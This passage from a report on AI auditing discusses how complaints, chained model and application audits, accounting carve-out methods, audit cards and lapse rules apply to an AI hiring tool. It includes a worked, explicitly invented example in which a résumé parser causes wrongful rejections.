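From December 2027, Article 26 will require a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, to inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and to stop using the system. A well-documented complaint could give the deployer that reason. An applicant can also complain directly to the authority.

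An answer to a complaint should offer more than an explanation. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Suppose a parser dropped an applicant's work history. *Recourse* would mean stopping the harm, for example by having a recruiter read the résumé before the job is filled. *Repair* would correct the record, *reparation* would compensate for a lost opportunity, and *prevention* would fix the parser before it affects the next applicant. The employer can arrange recourse, but only the provider can change the parser, so the employer has to pass the complaint on.

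### Who should do the work?

All this is a lot of work for people whom a system may already have harmed. They have to notice the fault, save the evidence and explain it to a company that could have found it first. Looking for harmful outputs can also be distressing. Deng and colleagues chose students for their first study partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities, but this left out some of the experience that makes user audits valuable.

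Paying people to audit would help, but it can take away their say in what to investigate. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) contrasts paid crowdworkers, who complete tasks set by someone else, with users who decide together what to investigate. Funding a union or consumer organisation to run its own audits would pay for the work and still let the people affected choose the questions.

The objection is a strong reason not to rely on user audits, but they are worth allowing because without them experts would miss faults that only some users can recognise. Providers and deployers should still have to test their systems before anyone complains. Once an applicant has sent in a dated refusal and a plausible account of what went wrong, the employer should have to search its records for similar cases, because the applicant can't.

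## Joining audits along the chain and reporting to each reader

An employer that searches its records after a complaint may find similar cases and still not know what caused them. The fault could be in the provider's product or the developer's model, and each may already have passed a separate audit. Those audits help the employer only if the auditors can build on one another's findings and report them in a form the next reader can use.

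### Three audits that feed one another

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed three kinds of audit. A *governance audit* examines the company that develops the model. A *model audit* examines the model after its initial training and before its release, and an *application audit* examines a product built on it.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | What the auditor produces | Who uses it next |
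|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Staff, premises, internal documents, training records | Permitted and forbidden uses, a record of how the company built the model, who is responsible for what | Application auditor, system provider |
| Model | The model, its settings and its training data | A report on what the model does well and badly | Application auditor, developer |
| Application | Often only black-box access and public documents | Records of how the product affects people | Developer, governance auditor |

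Suppose the model auditor finds that the model ranks German résumés badly. The application auditor then checks whether the provider sells its hiring tool to German employers and, if so, what it has done about the problem. Once the tool is in use, records of its mistakes go back to the developer, who can improve the model or correct the description of its limits. The governance auditor checks that somebody at the developer reads these records and acts on them.

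The three audits require different skills, so different organisations can do them. An existing inspector can sometimes take one on; a body that already tests medical devices, for example, could also audit devices that contain a language model. The division also assigns each question to an auditor who can answer it. A model auditor can find skewed training data, but what counts as unlawful discrimination depends on the use and the country, so Mökander and colleagues leave most of that question to the application audit.

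The scheme's designers had not tried it out, and it has a gap that matters for the hiring tool. Mökander and colleagues decided against governance audits of the companies that build products, because there are so many such companies. As a result, no one would check how the provider of the hiring tool decides which updates to test and when to release them. They also left open who should carry out the audits, and they don't explain how far one auditor may trust another's work, a question accountants have had to answer.

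### How accountants handle a supplier's supplier

Suppose a company pays its staff through an outside payroll firm. The company's auditor needs to know whether the payroll firm's figures are reliable, and so do the auditors of the firm's other customers. So that they don't each have to inspect it, the payroll firm hires one auditor and shares the report with them. This auditor examines the firm's *controls*, the steps it takes to prevent or catch mistakes, such as having a second person approve each payment.

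If the payroll firm itself relies on a cloud company, its report can deal with that company in two ways. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), an edition of the international standard ISAE 3402, defines both:

- Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor examines the relevant controls at the cloud company too.
- Under the *carve-out method*, the report describes what the cloud company does but leaves out its controls. The auditor still examines how the payroll firm keeps an eye on the cloud company, for instance by reading an audit report on it.

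Some controls are the customer's job, such as telling the payroll firm when an employee leaves. If the service depends on these controls, the report must list them and state that the auditor hasn't tested them.

A report on the technology company ANS (2025) uses a carve-out. ANS provides cloud hosting through Microsoft Azure, and the report explains that ANS can meet its commitments only if Azure also has suitable controls that work. The report doesn't disclose what those controls are, so a customer who wants to know has to look elsewhere.

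The inclusive method gives the reader more, but it is generally feasible only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it. The PCAOB's *AI 18* points out that the supplier's supplier usually isn't the auditor's client, so the auditor may be unable to get the evidence. (The PCAOB is the American board, mentioned earlier, that inspects listed companies' auditors, and "AI" here stands for "auditing interpretation".)

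### Applying this to a product built on another company's model

| Method | What it would mean for the hiring tool | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | One auditor examines the product and the developer's relevant practices | Common ownership, or a contract that gives the auditor access to the developer |
| Carve-out | The auditor examines the parser, instructions, filter and scoring, and how the provider checks new model versions | A separate audit of the same model version, which the reader can obtain |
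| Controls at the customer | The employer keeps its cut-off within the tested range and has someone read doubtful cases | An employer that knows about these tasks and has the staff for them |

A small provider can rarely persuade a large developer to admit its auditor, so most reports on such products will need a carve-out. It should exclude only the developer's practices, such as its training methods and security. The auditor must still test the model's behaviour inside the product, because the model does the ranking, and can do so by testing the finished product.

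Accountants' rules on naming suppliers are too weak for AI. The PCAOB ordinarily lets a company leave its supplier's supplier unnamed. An employer that doesn't know which model is inside a hiring tool can't find the right model audit, so the report has to give the model's name and version. Practitioners added a requirement to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that auditors identify external models and APIs and explain how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

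A bigger difference is that accountants mostly check whether a control worked as designed, but an AI filter can work as designed and still miss a quarter of the model's mistakes. The next auditor in the chain therefore needs the filter's error rate and the conditions it was tested under. Even then, the auditor can't assume that error rates measured separately will hold when the parts work together.

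Three of the accountants' rules would improve AI audits and need little change to apply to them. First, an auditor who tests how controls worked over a period must report every failure found, even if the overall result was good, because a failure that is minor for most customers may be serious for one. A model auditor should likewise report poor results on German résumés even if the model passes overall.

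A rule also forbids a company from dropping a subject because the result would probably be bad. A company that can't arrange access to its supplier, however, may have a good reason to switch from the inclusive method to a carve-out. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the auditor gives the reason for each exclusion.

An auditor who wants to use the work of a company's internal auditors has to test that work first, and remains responsible for the audit opinion. The auditor of the hiring tool could treat the model audit the same way. Suppose the model auditor reported errors on 2% of résumés. If the product's auditor repeats the test on 500 similar résumés, they should expect about ten errors, and chance could explain anything from four to sixteen. Thirty errors would be a reason to stop relying on the earlier result.

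Carve-outs can also pile up. An employer's report may exclude the provider, whose report excludes the developer, whose report excludes the cloud company. Each report is accurate, but there may be something that nobody examined. Someone, preferably the auditor closest to the final decision, should list every exclusion and check whether another audit covers it.

Accountants also have a stricter model, according to a comparison by the American accountants' institute, published by the US Department of Labor (2022). Managers may choose a carve-out in a SOC 2 report, the kind that ANS has, but in a broader examination of how a company manages cybersecurity risk, they answer for all the controls, including those that other companies operate. The broader approach suits an employer that claims its hiring process is fair, because unfair rejection harms an applicant just as much when a supplier caused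 it.

### One audit, three reports

ISAE 3402 reports are meant only for customers and their auditors. An AI audit has more kinds of reader, and few of them need, or are allowed, to see everything.

| Version | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The board and senior managers of the audited company, and in some cases regulators | All findings, evidence, reasoning and recommendations |
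| Technical summary | System providers, deployers and their auditors | Error rates under each condition, known failures, tested settings, tasks left to the customer |
| Public statement | Applicants, journalists and anyone else | The conclusion in plain words, and whom to contact |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the full report for boards and some regulators, a lightly redacted one for other staff and relevant public bodies, and a standard summary for everyone else. They propose no separate version for companies that build on the model, but Mökander and colleagues want auditors to select evidence for those companies. A version for them is the hardest to do without, because an employer can't choose a safe cut-off from a one-page public summary. It would also supply the test results that the EU's Model Documentation Form leaves out.

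Brundage and colleagues would let the company write the public summary and have the auditor confirm it is fair. It would be safer for the auditor to write it and the company to check it for errors and secrets, since a company is unlikely to choose the least flattering accurate wording. If the company disputes a finding, its objection and the auditor's answer belong in the full report.

Whoever writes them, all three versions should repeat the scope, the versions tested, the exclusions and the expiry conditions from the written description that the auditor and the company agreed on at the start. They should also state the auditor's access and the assurance level. The public statement may give each of these only a few words, but a reader can easily make an abstraction error if these items are left out.

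#### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a format for most of this. An audit card has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Under each heading, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. They can publish the card separately or add it to an existing report.

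Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, and their findings show why this is needed. Only seven reports specified the resources available to the evaluators, such as access, computing power or time. Three described how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, but these details tended to concern people hired for comparison tests, not the main evaluators. None stated what would make its findings obsolete. Many were developers' reports on their own models, so independent auditors may do better, and practice may have improved since.

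The card has an entry for what would make the findings obsolete but none for an assurance level, so auditors should add one. It also doesn't specify who may see which entries. Several of the ten experts interviewed for the paper wanted the entries ranked by importance for each kind of reader, which the researchers left for later work. Filling in a card takes time that a small auditor may not have. The format also doesn't prevent false entries, though a false statement about access is easier to challenge than no statement at all.

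### When a conclusion runs out

Under ISAE 3402, an auditor has no duty to do further work after the date of the report. That is a problem for AI products, because a provider may change one the following week. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of checks to the speed of change. An auditor would examine slow-moving matters, such as management and security, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor settings and the behaviour of the API. A conclusion whose assumptions no longer held would lapse, or drop to a lower level pending review.

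When audits depend on one another, a lapse in one can undermine others. For the hiring tool, the effects would be roughly as follows:

| Change | What lapses | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model audit, the product's error rates, the employer's own trial | Findings on how the provider approves updates |
| New parser | The product's error rates, the employer's own trial | The model audit |
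| New cut-off at one employer | That employer's trial | The model audit, other employers' trials |
| Provider stops testing updates | Findings on how it approves updates | Error rates for the current version |

Each audit report should therefore name the other audits it relies on. The contract clauses described earlier can specify who passes on news of a change.

No one has agreed how large a change must be before an audit lapses. If every corrected spelling mistake cancelled an audit, companies would stop making small improvements or stop reporting them. If only a new model counted, the provider could replace the parser without telling anyone. For small updates, the auditor and the company could agree in advance to rely on the comparison of old and new versions described earlier.

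A fixed end date is also necessary because findings can go out of date without any known change to the software, as in Barcelona. Twelve months would be a reasonable limit for a hiring tool, though no research supports that exact number.

### The hiring tool, from developer to applicant

The figures and events in this example are invented. A model auditor finds that on 2% of résumés the model makes a mistake that would put a qualified applicant below the cut-off. The provider has added a filter that compares the model's reasons for each low rank with the text of the résumé and sends doubtful cases to a recruiter. The filter catches 75% of such mistakes when the provider tests it alone. The provider combines the two results and tells customers to expect wrongful rejections in 0.5% of cases (0.02 × 0.25). For an employer with 40,000 applications a year, that is 200 people.

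The employer has recruiters reread a random sample of 5,000 applications without seeing the tool's ranking. At five minutes each, this takes more than 400 hours. They find 70 wrongful rejections, or 1.4%, which suggests about 560 among the 40,000. The difference is too large to be due to chance, because the range allowing for sampling error is about 430 to 690.

#### Finding the cause

The employer's count doesn't reveal what went wrong. At least three explanations fit it equally well:

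| Possible cause | Calculation | Audit that could find it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes more mistakes on this employer's résumés | 5.6% × 25% = 1.4% | Model audit | Queries to the model, with the employer's résumés as correct text |
| The filter catches fewer mistakes than in its own test | 2% × 70% = 1.4% | Application audit | The filter's decision on each of the model's mistakes |
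| Another part adds mistakes that the filter can't detect | 0.5% + 0.9% = 1.4% | Application audit | The text at every stage of the product |

The product's auditor takes the 70 cases and asks the provider for the original résumé, the text that the parser extracted, the model's answer and the filter's decision in each. In 25 cases, the text was complete, the model misjudged it and the filter missed the mistake. That corresponds to 200 of the 40,000 applications, as the provider predicted.

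In the other 45 cases, the résumé had two columns and the parser had dropped part of the work history. The model judged the applicant on incomplete text, and the filter found nothing wrong because it compared the model's reasons with that same text. These cases correspond to the remaining 360. The model audit and the filter test were both accurate, but neither had included the parser. Davis and colleagues list a related fault among those that auditors look for in aircraft, a failure that gives no warning to the people who need to know about it.

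To confirm the cause, the auditor restores the missing text and reruns the 45 résumés, and 43 now clear the cut-off. The auditor needs permission to insert text after the parser, but not the model's weights or the developer's help, as long as the same model version is still available.

The auditor still has to explain why the provider didn't notice, which requires access to the provider's change log, test records and staff. From these, the auditor learns that the provider replaced the parser in May and tested it only on single-column résumés, because its rules didn't require a test of the whole product unless the model was new. This is a governance audit of a product builder, a kind of audit that Mökander and colleagues left out.

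#### What each party is told

| Reader | What they learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's board | Everything, including the rule that let the new parser through | Change the rule and pay for the repair |
| Model developer | The 2% held up, but the model ranks people without warning when work history is missing | Make the model flag incomplete résumés |
| This employer | The rate is 1.4%, and two-column résumés have been at risk since May | Stop automatic rejections and reread résumés |
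| Provider's other customers | They have the same parser, but their error rate may differ | Check their own two-column résumés |
| Regulator, if it investigates | The full report, dated logs and test records | Decide whether either company broke the law |
| Recruiter | The extracted text may be missing jobs | Open the original before trusting a low rank |
| Applicant | The tool missed part of their work history, and a person will now read the résumé | Correct the record or challenge the decision |

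The employer can write to only 70 applicants at first, because 560 is an estimate and nobody knows who the others are. The provider can find most of the remaining parser cases, about 315 people, by running a corrected parser on all 40,000 résumés and looking for text that was missing before. The tool rejected about 175 other people because the model made an ordinary mistake and the filter missed it. Nothing in the records distinguishes them from applicants the tool rejected correctly, so the employer can find them only by having someone read the rejected résumés.

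The public statement could be as short as this:

> In September, an independent auditor checked how often version 4.2 of this tool wrongly rejected applicants at one employer. The rate was about 1.4%, mainly because the tool misread résumés with two columns. The auditor saw the text at each stage for 70 cases but did not see inside the language model, which another company supplies. The audit gives only limited assurance because the auditor relied on the provider's logs. The auditor did not have time to check for bias by sex or ethnicity. These findings lapse after twelve months, or earlier if the parser, model, filter or cut-off changes.

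Repairing the parser is one of those changes, so the 1.4% figure will no longer apply after the repair. The provider may again predict 0.5%, but someone has to check that prediction on the repaired product. A new random sample of 2,000 applications would be enough for a first answer. It should contain about ten wrongful rejections if the repair worked, and about 28 if it changed nothing.
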